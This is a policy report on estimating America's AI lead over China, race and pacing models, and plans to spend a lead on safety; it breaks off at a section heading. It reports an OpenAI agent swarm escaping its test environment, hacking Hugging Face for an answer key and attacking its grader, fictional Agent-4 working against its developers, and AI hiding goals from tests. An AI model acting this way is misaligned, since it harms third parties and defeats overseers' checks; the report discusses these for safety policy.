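Testing agreements also give the government data on what models can do, but they are voluntary. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI the following year, access to major new models before and after release. NIST calls CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 includes scores for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organizations. CAISI also tested versions of American models with some safeguards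 switched off, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do.

State laws are mainly about risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that have trained a model above the same 10²⁶ threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million. Normally every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. They must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law exempts these filings from public records requests. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident.

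A risk summary may hint at how advanced a model is, for example if a company writes that an unreleased model can break into well-defended networks. But neither law requires test scores on a common scale. Incident reports are even less useful for measuring a lead, because a very capable model generates none if it never causes an incident.

### Why a margin needs the rival's half

Public comparisons use release dates, but both countries' companies may have finished their models some time earlier, so

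actual lead = public lead + home delay − rival's delay

Suppose the public lead is six months and American companies keep a new model for three months before releasing it. If Chinese companies release theirs immediately, the actual lead is nine months. If they also wait three months, it is six, and if they wait six months, it is three.

A government can learn from laboratory reports only how long its own companies hold models before releasing them. If it compared its own unreleased models with its rival's released ones, it would overstate its lead by the full length of the rival's delay. That delay could also grow without warning, because a state can tell its companies to stop publishing.

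### How far behind are Chinese models?

CAISI uses *item response theory*, a statistical method from educational testing, to judge which American and Chinese models are equally good. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the record of which models solved which tasks.

CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 a score of 800, plus or minus 28, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260. Every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about ten, so if DeepSeek V4 solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

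The statistical error in this estimate, 28 points, amounts to only about two weeks, because the American frontier had risen by about 460 points in those eight months, or nearly 60 a month. The choice of tests matters much more. DeepSeek's own published results made V4 look about as capable as American models only two months old. CAISI's tests included private ones that DeepSeek was less likely to have trained on. On one of these, a test of abstract reasoning, V4 scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent.

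The research group Epoch AI measures how far Chinese models trail American ones, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model and counts the time since the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The measured gap grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears. From 2023 to December 2025, the gap averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. It was longest just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4.

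With this method, a tiny difference in scores can add months to the measured gap. In late December 2025 the best Chinese model in the index, Qwen3-Max, scored 145.3 (uncertainty range 139.8 to 153.2). OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 146.8, so the gap was more than eight months. If Epoch AI had treated scores within 1.5 points as equal, the gap would have been two or three months shorter.

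Some estimates from 2026 are lower. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch had earlier noted that this gap closely resembles the one between China and the United States, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the newsletter Interconnects suggested that the gap had fallen to perhaps three to five months, from a debated six to nine.

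| Estimate | What it compares | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | American and Chinese models | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | American models and DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Closed and open-weight models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | American models and GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Interconnects, July 2026 | American and Chinese models, after Kimi K3 | 3 to 5 months |

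How far ahead a country is can depend heavily on the skill tested, as the results for Kimi K3 show. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the newest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites, and that American policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates of a 6-to-12-month lead. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published results for a simulated attack on a company's network. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, with 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of break-in, which the best American models achieved in about 20 tasks. These results were preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from a single benchmark.

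The gap may also be widening again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could be up to nine months, citing pressure from export controls and a crackdown on training models with the outputs of American models.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) cited 2.7 percent from Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. These are differences in performance scores, so they can't be converted directly into months. Near the top of a test, a small difference in scores can also mean a large difference in ability. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96, so V4 made more than twice as many mistakes.

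### How laboratories and agencies can bend the estimate

Developers tend to choose tests that make their models look good. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 models on standard coding tests, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

American laboratories have reasons to slant what they tell the government. A company that wants lighter regulation or tighter export controls might emphasize how close China is. One that wants government contracts might exaggerate its progress, while one that fears being ordered to slow down might understate its progress. These incentives don't show that any company has misled officials.

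A government can limit exaggeration by testing a model directly, because a company can't easily make its model pass a private test that is too hard for it. But the company can still hold back its best model, so the government should treat test results as a minimum estimate of its own country's capability.

Agencies have interests too. NIST describes CAISI as part of its effort to advance American leadership in AI, which could tempt CAISI to make the lead look large. CAISI takes some precautions against this. It chose its tests for DeepSeek V4 before seeing the results, and it reproduced some of the developers' own scores to check that it was running their models properly. It also used Z.ai's recommended prompt for mathematics, without which GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower.

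Commentators can have a stake as well. The UK's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models lagged further behind in some tests than in its narrow cyber tasks. The newsletter Import AI links this to the idea that such models can look strong but generalize less well. The idea is plausible, but Jack Clark, who writes the newsletter, co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models.

The estimate of the rival's unreleased models is checked the least, because outsiders can't repeat a secret assessment. The missile gap shows how inaccurate such an assessment can become when the agency making it also wants more weapons.

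### A race in which only one state knows the margin

Armstrong and colleagues solved their model only for races in which both states have the same kind of information. The example below is this report's own calculation, which applies their rules to a race in which one state knows something the other does not.

There are two states, with *μ* at 2 and enmity at 1. The rival doesn't know either state's capability and doesn't suspect that the other state has a report, so it behaves as it would if neither state knew anything. At these values, that means taking full precautions.

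If the informed state is ahead, it also takes full precautions and wins. If it is behind by Δ < 1, it can still win by choosing a safety level just below 1 − Δ. Losing is worth nothing to it at this level of enmity, so it cuts safety to that level, and the risk of disaster is Δ. If it is behind by 1 or more, no safety level lets it win without a disaster, and the rival wins with full precautions.

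The probability density of being behind by Δ is (2 − Δ)/4, so the average risk is

∫₀¹ Δ × (2 − Δ)/4 dΔ = 1/6

This is about 17 percent, compared with 0, 1/3 and 5/12 when both states have no, private and public information. All of the risk comes from races in which the informed state is behind:

| Gap | Risk if only one state knows and it is ahead | Risk if only one state knows and it is behind | Risk if both know |
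|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only the laggard knows the gap, the danger grows as the gap widens, until catching up becomes impossible, because the laggard has to give up more precautions to win. Lower enmity reduces the danger here too. At an enmity of 0.5, the laggard cuts its precautions only if it is less than 0.5 behind, and the average risk falls to about 5 percent.

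A real rival would know something about its own capability. If it knows this exactly but still knows nothing about the other state or its report, it chooses a safety level equal to half its capability at an enmity of 1. The informed state can win with any safety level below its own capability minus half the rival's, so it chooses the highest such level, up to 1.

In the earlier race between capabilities of 1.6 and 1.4, an informed leader chooses a safety level of 0.9, compared with 0.8 under private information and 0.2 under public information.

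Averaged over all possible races, the risk without the report is 33 percent. It falls to 17 percent when the report shows that the state is ahead and rises to 50 percent when it shows that the state is behind. The average stays at 33 percent, so in this version the report makes some races safer and others more dangerous by the same amount.

In this model, confirming a lead makes a state more careful as long as the rival doesn't find out. A government with a narrow lead therefore has a safety reason to keep the report secret, while one with a lead of 1 or more can publish it without making the race more dangerous. In practice, much of the American lead is already public because CAISI publishes its estimates, so the government's private knowledge is mainly about unreleased models.

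### If the rival suspects or obtains the report

If the rival obtains the report and both states know this, they are in a race with public information. In the first example, an informed state with a lead of 0.2 could win with no risk before the leak but would face a risk of 80 percent after it.

If the rival steals the report without anyone noticing, the rival gains the advantage. When the rival is behind by less than 1, it cuts its precautions and overtakes the unsuspecting leader. When it is ahead, it knows that the other state will try to finish just in front of a fully careful opponent, so it needs to drop only slightly below full safety to win. In the first example, the average risk is again 1/6, but the rival now wins seven races out of eight.

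A rival is also quite likely to suspect that the report exists without knowing its contents, because the reporting laws and the existence of the testing agreements are public. In the first example, such a rival could take 99 percent of the possible precautions instead of 100 and win nearly all the races in which the informed state had planned to overtake it narrowly. The informed state would expect this and cut its own precautions further. The rival has no stable safety level, because it always gains by going slightly lower until it reaches zero. At zero it would gain by adding some precautions back, since it could still win with them whenever it was well ahead.

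The calculation does give an answer if the rival has to choose first and the informed state can see its choice. In that case, the rival's best safety level is two-thirds, and the average risk rises from 17 to 28 percent. Even an informed leader has to give up some precautions if its lead is less than one-third.

### How long can progress stay hidden before pacing fails?

When states can respond to each other over time, secrecy makes it harder for each to trust that the other is keeping to a slow pace. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay, *L*, between building a model and deploying it. Each developer sees its own progress immediately but its rival's only after the delay. Only deployed models produce profits and danger.

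Both developers begin by pacing, advancing at the speed of safety work, *g*. A developer that secretly switches to full speed gains a lead of (1 − *g*) × *L* before its rival notices. The rival then races too but never catches up.

Whether this temptation destroys pacing depends on the effective hazard. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the delay. If it is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay. Between the cutoffs, provided the risk never reaches the upper one, pacing survives only up to a maximum delay, at which cheating and pacing are equally profitable.

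The table applies their formula to the profit, discount and safety rates from their earlier example, where the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. For simplicity, it assumes that the rate of disaster is constant above the safety threshold.

| Rate of disaster | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

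The delays are in the model's units of time, which nobody has matched to months of AI development. When the danger is greater, developers can sustain pacing despite longer delays, because a developer that cheats has more to lose from the race that follows. Racing is also an equilibrium at every delay, so transparency makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

A confidential report to a developer's own government does not help a foreign rival learn of the developer's progress any sooner. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their progress before deployment, for example through an outside evaluator such as METR. A government that received reports from all its laboratories could reassure each one about the others, but to reassure another state, it would have to show that state some of the same evidence.

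### When faster monitoring makes things worse

In the pacing model, a shorter delay never hurts. But Fudenberg and Koh show in *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026) that faster news can do harm when competitors distrust each other. In their model, when one company stops for good, the other learns of it only after a random delay, and the danger ends once both have stopped.

In one of their examples, the rate of disaster is 1, so disaster ends a race after one unit of time on average. Measured in multiples of a company's current rate of profit, stopping together is worth 10, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping while the rival never does is worth 0.74. If each company knows that the other is rational, endless racing is an equilibrium only when news that a company has stopped takes 15 units or more to reach its rival on average. With a 15-unit delay, a company that stops first has only about a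 6 percent chance that its rival finds out before a disaster. Stopping together is worth so much more than racing that even this small chance is enough to justify stopping first.

Suppose each company fears that the other will never stop, whatever it learns. Rational companies can end the race either by both stopping at an agreed time or by one stopping first and hoping that the other follows.

Under an agreement to stop together, each company can cheat by racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. This is dangerous when news of the other's stopping arrives slowly, because a disaster may strike during the wait. Faster news makes waiting safer, and so makes the agreement harder to keep. But it also makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival will follow sooner.

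The table uses the formulas in *Racing to Ruin* for companies that each see only an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. Stopping is worthwhile when the expected gain exceeds 0.40, the expected loss from stopping while the other never does.

| Average delay | Expected gain from stopping together | Expected gain from stopping first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.08 | The companies can stop together, but may also race |
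| 1 | 0.26 | 0.29 | Both race until disaster |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.42 | Stopping first is worthwhile |

Endless racing is the only outcome when the average delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 units. Cutting the delay from 4 units to 1 therefore ends the agreement, and cutting it again to 0.5 gives each company a reason to stop racing even without an agreement.

With these numbers, faster monitoring does harm only if each company puts the chance that the other is rational between about 7 and 12 percent. If the chance is higher, it becomes worthwhile to stop first before the agreement breaks down. If it is below about 5 percent, no monitoring is fast enough to make either kind of stop worthwhile.

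## Can a national lead be spent on safety?

Some of those who expect a lead to give a state room to slow down propose planning for it. The state would build up its lead, reach the dangerous stage of AI development well before its rival, and then slow down to make its systems safe. On this view, cutting off China's chip supply today could give the leading state time to be cautious later.

Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which summarizes a longer report, recommends extending the American lead "to buy more time to manage risks" and to gain leverage in negotiations. According to *ChanaMessinger's Shortform*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants a lead so that the United States can avoid a tight race in which caution disappears. But someone can want a lead for safety and still be unwilling to give any of it up.

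### Who would actually slow down?

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the best-known recent case for a large lead. It argues that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening chip controls and stopping Chinese laboratories from *distilling* American models (training their own models on the outputs). It warns that in a close race, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them.

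That is a reason to prefer a wide gap to a narrow one, but Anthropic doesn't commit to slowing down once the gap is wide. In its favorable scenario for 2028, the lead gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules for AI, but the lead is still growing. It would normally shrink if anyone were using it to slow down. Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told the Senate that the United States and its allies should keep "as large of a lead as possible," a goal that sets no size at which the lead is large enough.

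Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* comes a little closer to proposing that a national lead be used for safety. He wants outside experts to test powerful models and the government to be able to block the release of dangerous ones, which could delay a company by months. But he treats this as a separate policy from denying chips to China, and doesn't propose using the lead gained from denying chips to make room for those delays. His later essays on pacing do call for slower progress.

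Other writers propose using up the lead on safety work. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) ranks plans by how much political will they need. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years of lead time for safety work. In Plan C, the leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months to use.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, adopted similar labels in *AI 2040*, which it published in July 2026. Its Plan C, as Timewell summarizes it, is to use up some of the lead on safety. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* explains how this would work for a leader that is 1 to 12 months ahead. The leader continues until its AI could, with some further work, take over both AI research and safety research, and then pauses. It waits until then because more capable AI can do more safety research per month, so a late pause achieves more than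 an early one of the same length. It uses most but not all of its lead, because the AIs that take over will also need time to proceed carefully.

Waiting is also dangerous because the leader could lose control of its AI before it reaches the stopping point. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a leader that has let safety work fall too far behind no longer wants to pause. The roadmap accepts some of this risk. It describes an AI takeover as arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C, and says companies will probably do something less reasonable than that plan in practice.

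### A two-month lead in "AI 2027"

The same group's earlier scenario, AI 2027, shows a government using up a lead month by month. It centers on two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, which is two months behind.

In August 2027 the White House responds to the race by tightening chip controls and asking the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centers. Chinese overtures about an arms control treaty fail. In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. The company hesitates to stop using it because DeepCent is so close behind. Then someone leaks the evidence to the press, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down. The lead is two months both before and after the leak, so the decision changes because of public anger and evidence of danger rather than news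 about the margin.

OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains a model whose reasoning people can follow. The new model makes AI research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. By December OpenBrain has lost its lead. But the President has made five other American companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent. DeepCent has 10 percent. By February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again, helped by American cyberattacks that slow Chinese progress by 40 percent.

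In the scenario, a two-month lead allows about three months of safety work, and an advantage in computing power then restores the lead. The President presses this new advantage, picking a strategy called "We win, they lose" when offered a choice between racing hard and making a deal.

The scenario is fiction, so it is evidence only of what careful forecasters found plausible. In its other ending, the committee has the same two-month lead and keeps racing. The forecasters wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control, so its success is less informative. They say the slowdown ending isn't a recommendation.

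### What a six-month lead buys

Suppose the leader is six months ahead and stops capability work completely, but wants to keep a lead of two months in reserve. Progress is measured in months of work at the normal pace, and the rival's normal speed is 1:

lead left = 6 − progress the rival steals − (rival's speed × months of pause)

| What the rival does | Lead left after a four-month pause | Longest pause that leaves two months |
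|---|---|---|
| Continues at its normal speed | 2 months | 4 months |
| Slows to half speed because it has less new work to copy | 4 months | 8 months |
| Speeds up by half when it sees the pause | None | 2.7 months |
| Steals three months' worth of work, then continues at normal speed | Rival is 1 month ahead | 1 month |

The leader could slow down instead of stopping. If the leader works at half speed for eight months while the rival keeps its normal speed, the leader loses four months of its lead, the same as in a four-month pause.

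The second row may be too optimistic. A rival that is six months behind still has six months of the leader's work to copy, so if the leader pauses, the rival might not slow down until it has nearly caught up. Overtaking the leader would be harder. Suppose the leader goes at half speed indefinitely, and the rival can only copy what the leader did six months earlier. The lead falls to three months' worth of normal progress and stays there. If the rival could maintain full speed on its own, the lead would be gone after a year.

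*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes an early slowdown as "basically free" when Chinese progress comes mostly from leaked American models and methods, because American companies could then slow to the pace China would keep anyway. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, makes a similar argument in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American progress also slows China's.

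How much an American slowdown would also slow Chinese laboratories depends on what they get from the United States. Anthropic says they stay close by distilling American models and by using American chips, which they smuggle in or rent abroad. A laboratory that relies on distillation would have less to learn from if American progress slowed, but one that relies on chips could continue its own research. Anthropic also credits these laboratories with world-class talent, which suggests that they would keep making some progress on their own.

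Uncertainty about the margin shortens the pause further, because a cautious leader has to plan for the smallest lead it might really have.

Even four months may be too short to solve alignment, the problem of making AI want what its developers intend. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that nobody should expect to solve it in three months and that it would probably take more than a year. One reason is that a capable AI with the wrong goals might hide them, so testing wouldn't reveal the failure. Developers might also have to stop and retrain several times on the way to superintelligence. This is one forecaster's judgment, but if he is roughly right, the United States' current lead could allow enough time for a useful round of tests and repairs but not for a solution.

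### Would the leader ever begin?

A government that plans to slow down later may never decide the time is right, because it may think a three-month lead is too short and then worry about theft when it has six. According to Quartz's summary of his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei has argued that the prize is so attractive that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow it down.

One answer is to choose the stopping point in advance and define it by what the AI can do, as the roadmap does, not by the size of the lead. Officials then don't have to decide under pressure whether they are far enough ahead. They could still abandon the plan, so the rule would have to be hard to change, for example by being written into law.

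The value of finishing first may also rise toward the end of the race. Amodei compares a country with powerful AI facing a rival three years behind to Second World War marines fighting medieval swordsmen. Small differences in growth could matter too. If AI let the American economy grow by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would increase ninefold in ten years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). So under the plan, the leader would slow down when each month of lead may be worth the most.

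But this is also when safety work may be most valuable. Suppose a leader is 95 percent sure to win, has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster if it wins, and regards a rival's victory as equally bad. Its chance of winning without a disaster is 76 percent. If a pause would halve the risk of disaster, it is worthwhile as long as the leader's chance of winning stays above about 84 percent. A leader that saw a rival's victory as less bad than a disaster would accept a larger drop. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much a few months of safety work would reduce the risk, and nobody has good evidence on that.

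### Provoking the rival

The rival may not wait quietly while the leader builds its lead, an objection to the strategy that Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman have raised. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* illustrates it by imagining the roles reversed. China is close to superintelligence and refuses to discuss how to govern it. Members of Congress come to believe that trying to catch up is useless, and that the United States could win a war now but would have no chance later. The lagging state therefore has a reason to fight before the lead becomes permanent. In the early 1950s it was the leading state where some wanted to fight early, as some American officers hoped to act before their country's nuclear lead ran out.

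Anthropic expects the opposite, that an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression and give Beijing a reason to cooperate. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reports that the AI Futures Project also thinks China might accept joint regulation, because it is losing and an enforced tie would improve its position. Both could be right about a lead that already exists. The dangerous period is while the leader is still building its lead, because the laggard can still hope to prevent it.

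Using up the lead on safety might not calm the rival. In AI 2027, China considers war in December 2027, when the two sides' AI systems are about equally capable. It fears the American advantage in computing power, which will soon produce another lead. To reassure China, the United States would have to limit how quickly it could speed up again.

Some ways of building a lead are less provocative than others. Messinger thinks a lead gained mainly by protecting secrets adds little risk, while one gained by pushing research forward could speed up the race. Better security would also protect the leader from theft during a pause. In the example above, theft cuts the longest pause from four months to one.

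### The case against slowing at all

Other critics think that any slowdown wastes the advantage because it gives China time to catch up and delays medical discoveries and economic growth. Astral Codex Ten supports a slowdown but takes the concern about delayed progress seriously, and says that blocking technological progress has historically been one of the worst possible bets. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics also remain possible during a pause, and AI might help prevent them. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* paraphrases a further objection from critics, that markets can handle alignment and that nothing has gone badly wrong so far.

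If that objection is correct, a pause has drawbacks and no benefits. But an OpenAI model has already broken out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, in search of an answer key, according to 80,000 Hours. This small-scale failure is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies have the problem under control, though it doesn't show that a future system would cause a catastrophe.

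On prosperity, Alexander replies that even the slower path would bring faster growth than opponents of a slowdown expect. If they want a cancer cure by 2050, he writes, the plan would give them one by 2035. This argument holds only if AI is about to transform the economy. He concedes that if AI will merely produce some useful inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything.

He is also defending a slowdown of about ten years. A four-month pause would delay the benefits by roughly four months, which is a real loss to people who are ill, but a much smaller one than a ten-year delay. Shortening the pause doesn't weaken the security objection in the same way, because even a short pause could be very damaging if it let the rival overtake. A confirmed lead is directly relevant to the security objection but has little to do with the argument about prosperity.

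### A country's lead and a laboratory's lead

A country can be far ahead while none of its companies has any room to slow down. Suppose two American laboratories are two weeks apart and the best Chinese one is six months behind the leader. If the leading laboratory alone pauses for four months, its American competitor catches up in two weeks and pulls ahead. The laboratory that paused ends up three and a half months behind, while American progress as a whole has slowed by only two weeks.

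Suppose a country leads its rivals in AI by six months, and its top laboratory is two weeks ahead of its second. If both laboratories pause for four months, the country still leads by two months and the first laboratory is still two weeks ahead of the second. But the country can use those four months only if somebody can make both companies stop. A laboratory that pauses alone has only its lead over its closest competitor, whether that competitor is at home or abroad.

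In Anthropic's favorable scenario for 2028, a few laboratories share the frontier, all of them American, and China is one to two years behind. The paper warns that Chinese competition could make companies careless, but in this scenario the American companies would still be competing with each other.

In AI 2027, by contrast, the foreign rival, DeepCent, limits how much time OpenBrain can spare. The other American companies start out 3 to 9 months behind OpenBrain, but Chinese spies bring DeepCent closer than that. A government would therefore need to know the leading company's margin over both domestic and foreign rivals before deciding how much time it had.

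### What a government would need

To spend a lead on safety, a government first needs power over training. If it can only block a model's release, as Amodei proposes, a company can still use the model internally to build the next one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that Congress create a board of technical experts with binding authority over decisions to train new models or give them wider permissions. The proposal is for a single government project, but a board with similar powers could set a common limit for private laboratories.

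That limit would have to cover every leading domestic company. Kokotajlo suggests rules on computing power, such as requiring companies to use 80 percent of it to serve customers and no more than 20 percent for research. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory working at full speed puts 50 percent into capability research and 5 percent into safety, so a 20 percent limit would force a large cut. The limit would also restrict safety research unless the law exempted it, and an exemption would tempt companies to relabel other work as safety.

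A pause also needs people and computers doing safety work, or it only uses up the lead. In AI 2027, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside experts, which multiplies its alignment expertise by five. A country with far more computing power than its rival could also use a small share to match the rival and put much of the rest into safety. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, so 9 percent of the American total would match all of China's. But this works less well if several American laboratories divide the 9 percent and repeat each other's experiments.

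Officials would have to decide in advance what starts the pause, what ends it, and how small a lead they would accept. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes two teams to inform such decisions. One would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage of development and would be separate from the people managing that risk. The other would track rivals' progress and plan for crises. Officials would need findings from both, because they might pause for too long if they considered only the danger, or never pause if they considered only the rival.

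The government would also need something to offer the rival. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A, the AI Futures Project's preferred plan, as at its simplest an arms control deal in which neither country has to worry that the other is cutting corners. If both slow down equally, the slowdown doesn't use up the lead. But Plan A also lets other countries catch up, so the United States would eventually give up its lead anyway. The project's forecasters put the chance of something like Plan A at 5 to 20 percent.

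Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. The American lead would have to cover the time until China agreed. If the lead were six months, the United States kept two of those months in reserve, and China continued at its normal speed, American negotiators would have four months to reach an agreement with American laboratories stopped completely, or eight with them working at half speed.

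## What have the United States and China done about the AI gap since 2025?

The US government has treated its lead over China as a reason to keep moving fast. It has withheld some chips from China, though not consistently, and has asked American companies to take voluntary safety measures. Chinese leaders have acknowledged that China is behind, and have pushed for faster domestic development while calling for international cooperation. The clearest act of restraint came from a company, Anthropic, which delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

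### The American policy of speed

President Trump chose to move fast on AI before CAISI had measured the gap. In January 2025, days after taking office, he signed an executive order that made it national policy to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI. The same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best public American ones. Trump called the release a wake-up call and said American companies had to concentrate on winning.

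In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which described the United States as the world leader in data centers, computing hardware and models. The plan mainly recommended removing regulations, building data centers and power supplies faster, and getting allies to adopt American technology. To keep advanced chips from rivals, it recommended closing gaps in the export controls on chipmaking equipment and checking where the chips ended up. It also called for more research on understanding and controlling AI systems and for testing the most advanced models for national security risks, but it did not require any company to slow down.

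The US government was less consistent about denying chips to China than about speeding up AI development at home. In April 2025 it restricted sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier controls, and in July it reversed that decision. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a 25 percent cut. He said this was compatible with keeping the American lead. A government that wanted the largest possible lead would have blocked H200 sales, so commercial aims were competing with the aim of denying chips to China.

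By July 2026, Trump was describing the United States as well ahead of China in AI and arguing that it had to expand its energy infrastructure quickly to stay there, according to IANS's *Trump vows to keep US ahead of China in AI* (2026). The same month, Kimi K3 set off reports that the US lead had almost disappeared.

Trump wanted American companies to compete harder when R1 made the race look close, and he wanted to build faster to keep the lead when he thought the country was well ahead. Because he favored speed in both cases, it is hard to argue that his belief in a large lead caused the policy.

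### China's response to being behind

In April 2025, Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's top bodies, that China should face up to the gap in AI and redouble its efforts, according to the state news agency Xinhua. He called for self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software. He also said AI brought unprecedented risks and had to stay safe and controllable.

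That August the Chinese government published "AI Plus", a policy to spread AI through the economy. The policy's targets are more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. China can meet these targets with models several months behind the best, so it has a reason to keep developing AI even if it never takes the lead.

Abroad, China presented itself as a supporter of common rules. Three days after the White House published its plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization at a conference in Shanghai. If the organization shared technology as well as safety rules, it would also help a country that was behind catch up, so we can infer little from the proposal about how much China values safety.

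Since 2023, China has required companies to put many public chatbots through a security assessment and register them with the government. This can delay a product, but the rules mostly cover what a chatbot may say, including on politics, and don't limit how fast a laboratory improves its models.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese laboratories took fewer precautions than American ones in this period, as several race models predict for the side that is behind. In September 2025, CAISI tested DeepSeek's models with a common *jailbreak*, a technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. But CAISI has an interest in showing that American models are better, and DeepSeek may have had weaker safeguards because it had fewer staff and less money, not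 because it was rushing to catch up.

### The call to pace the frontier

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published the first of his essays on pacing. One of his two reasons for slowing down was that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Neither reason was about the size of the American lead.

Amodei's other reason was the incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Nobody had asked the agents to attack their targets, which had nothing to do with their task, and they also tried to hack the system that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

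He had not supported a pause in 2023, when he thought models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Now he thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing could provide this time without giving up the American lead. That would be difficult if only the United States slowed down, because a one-year delay is twice as long as its lead of about six months. The plan therefore depends on China also slowing down, either because it agrees to or because it lacks chips. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that the United States seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

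Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed with the first essay, according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026). Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over concerns about AI, wanted the United States and China to slow down together. He warned that otherwise a race with China could be just as dangerous as the one between companies.

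Critics questioned whether Amodei was the right person to set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was leading in AI, had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to go public. A common limit on the pace of AI development would tend to keep Anthropic ahead. That would have given Musk and Altman a reason to oppose the limit, but they didn't.

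Their support required little sacrifice, however. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that OpenAI announced a large set of products on September 29 meant to make AI more capable and independent. The same day, Altman said the company would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions." OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Delaying a share sale may reduce the pressure on a company to grow, but it doesn't slow the company's research.

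### How American politicians replied

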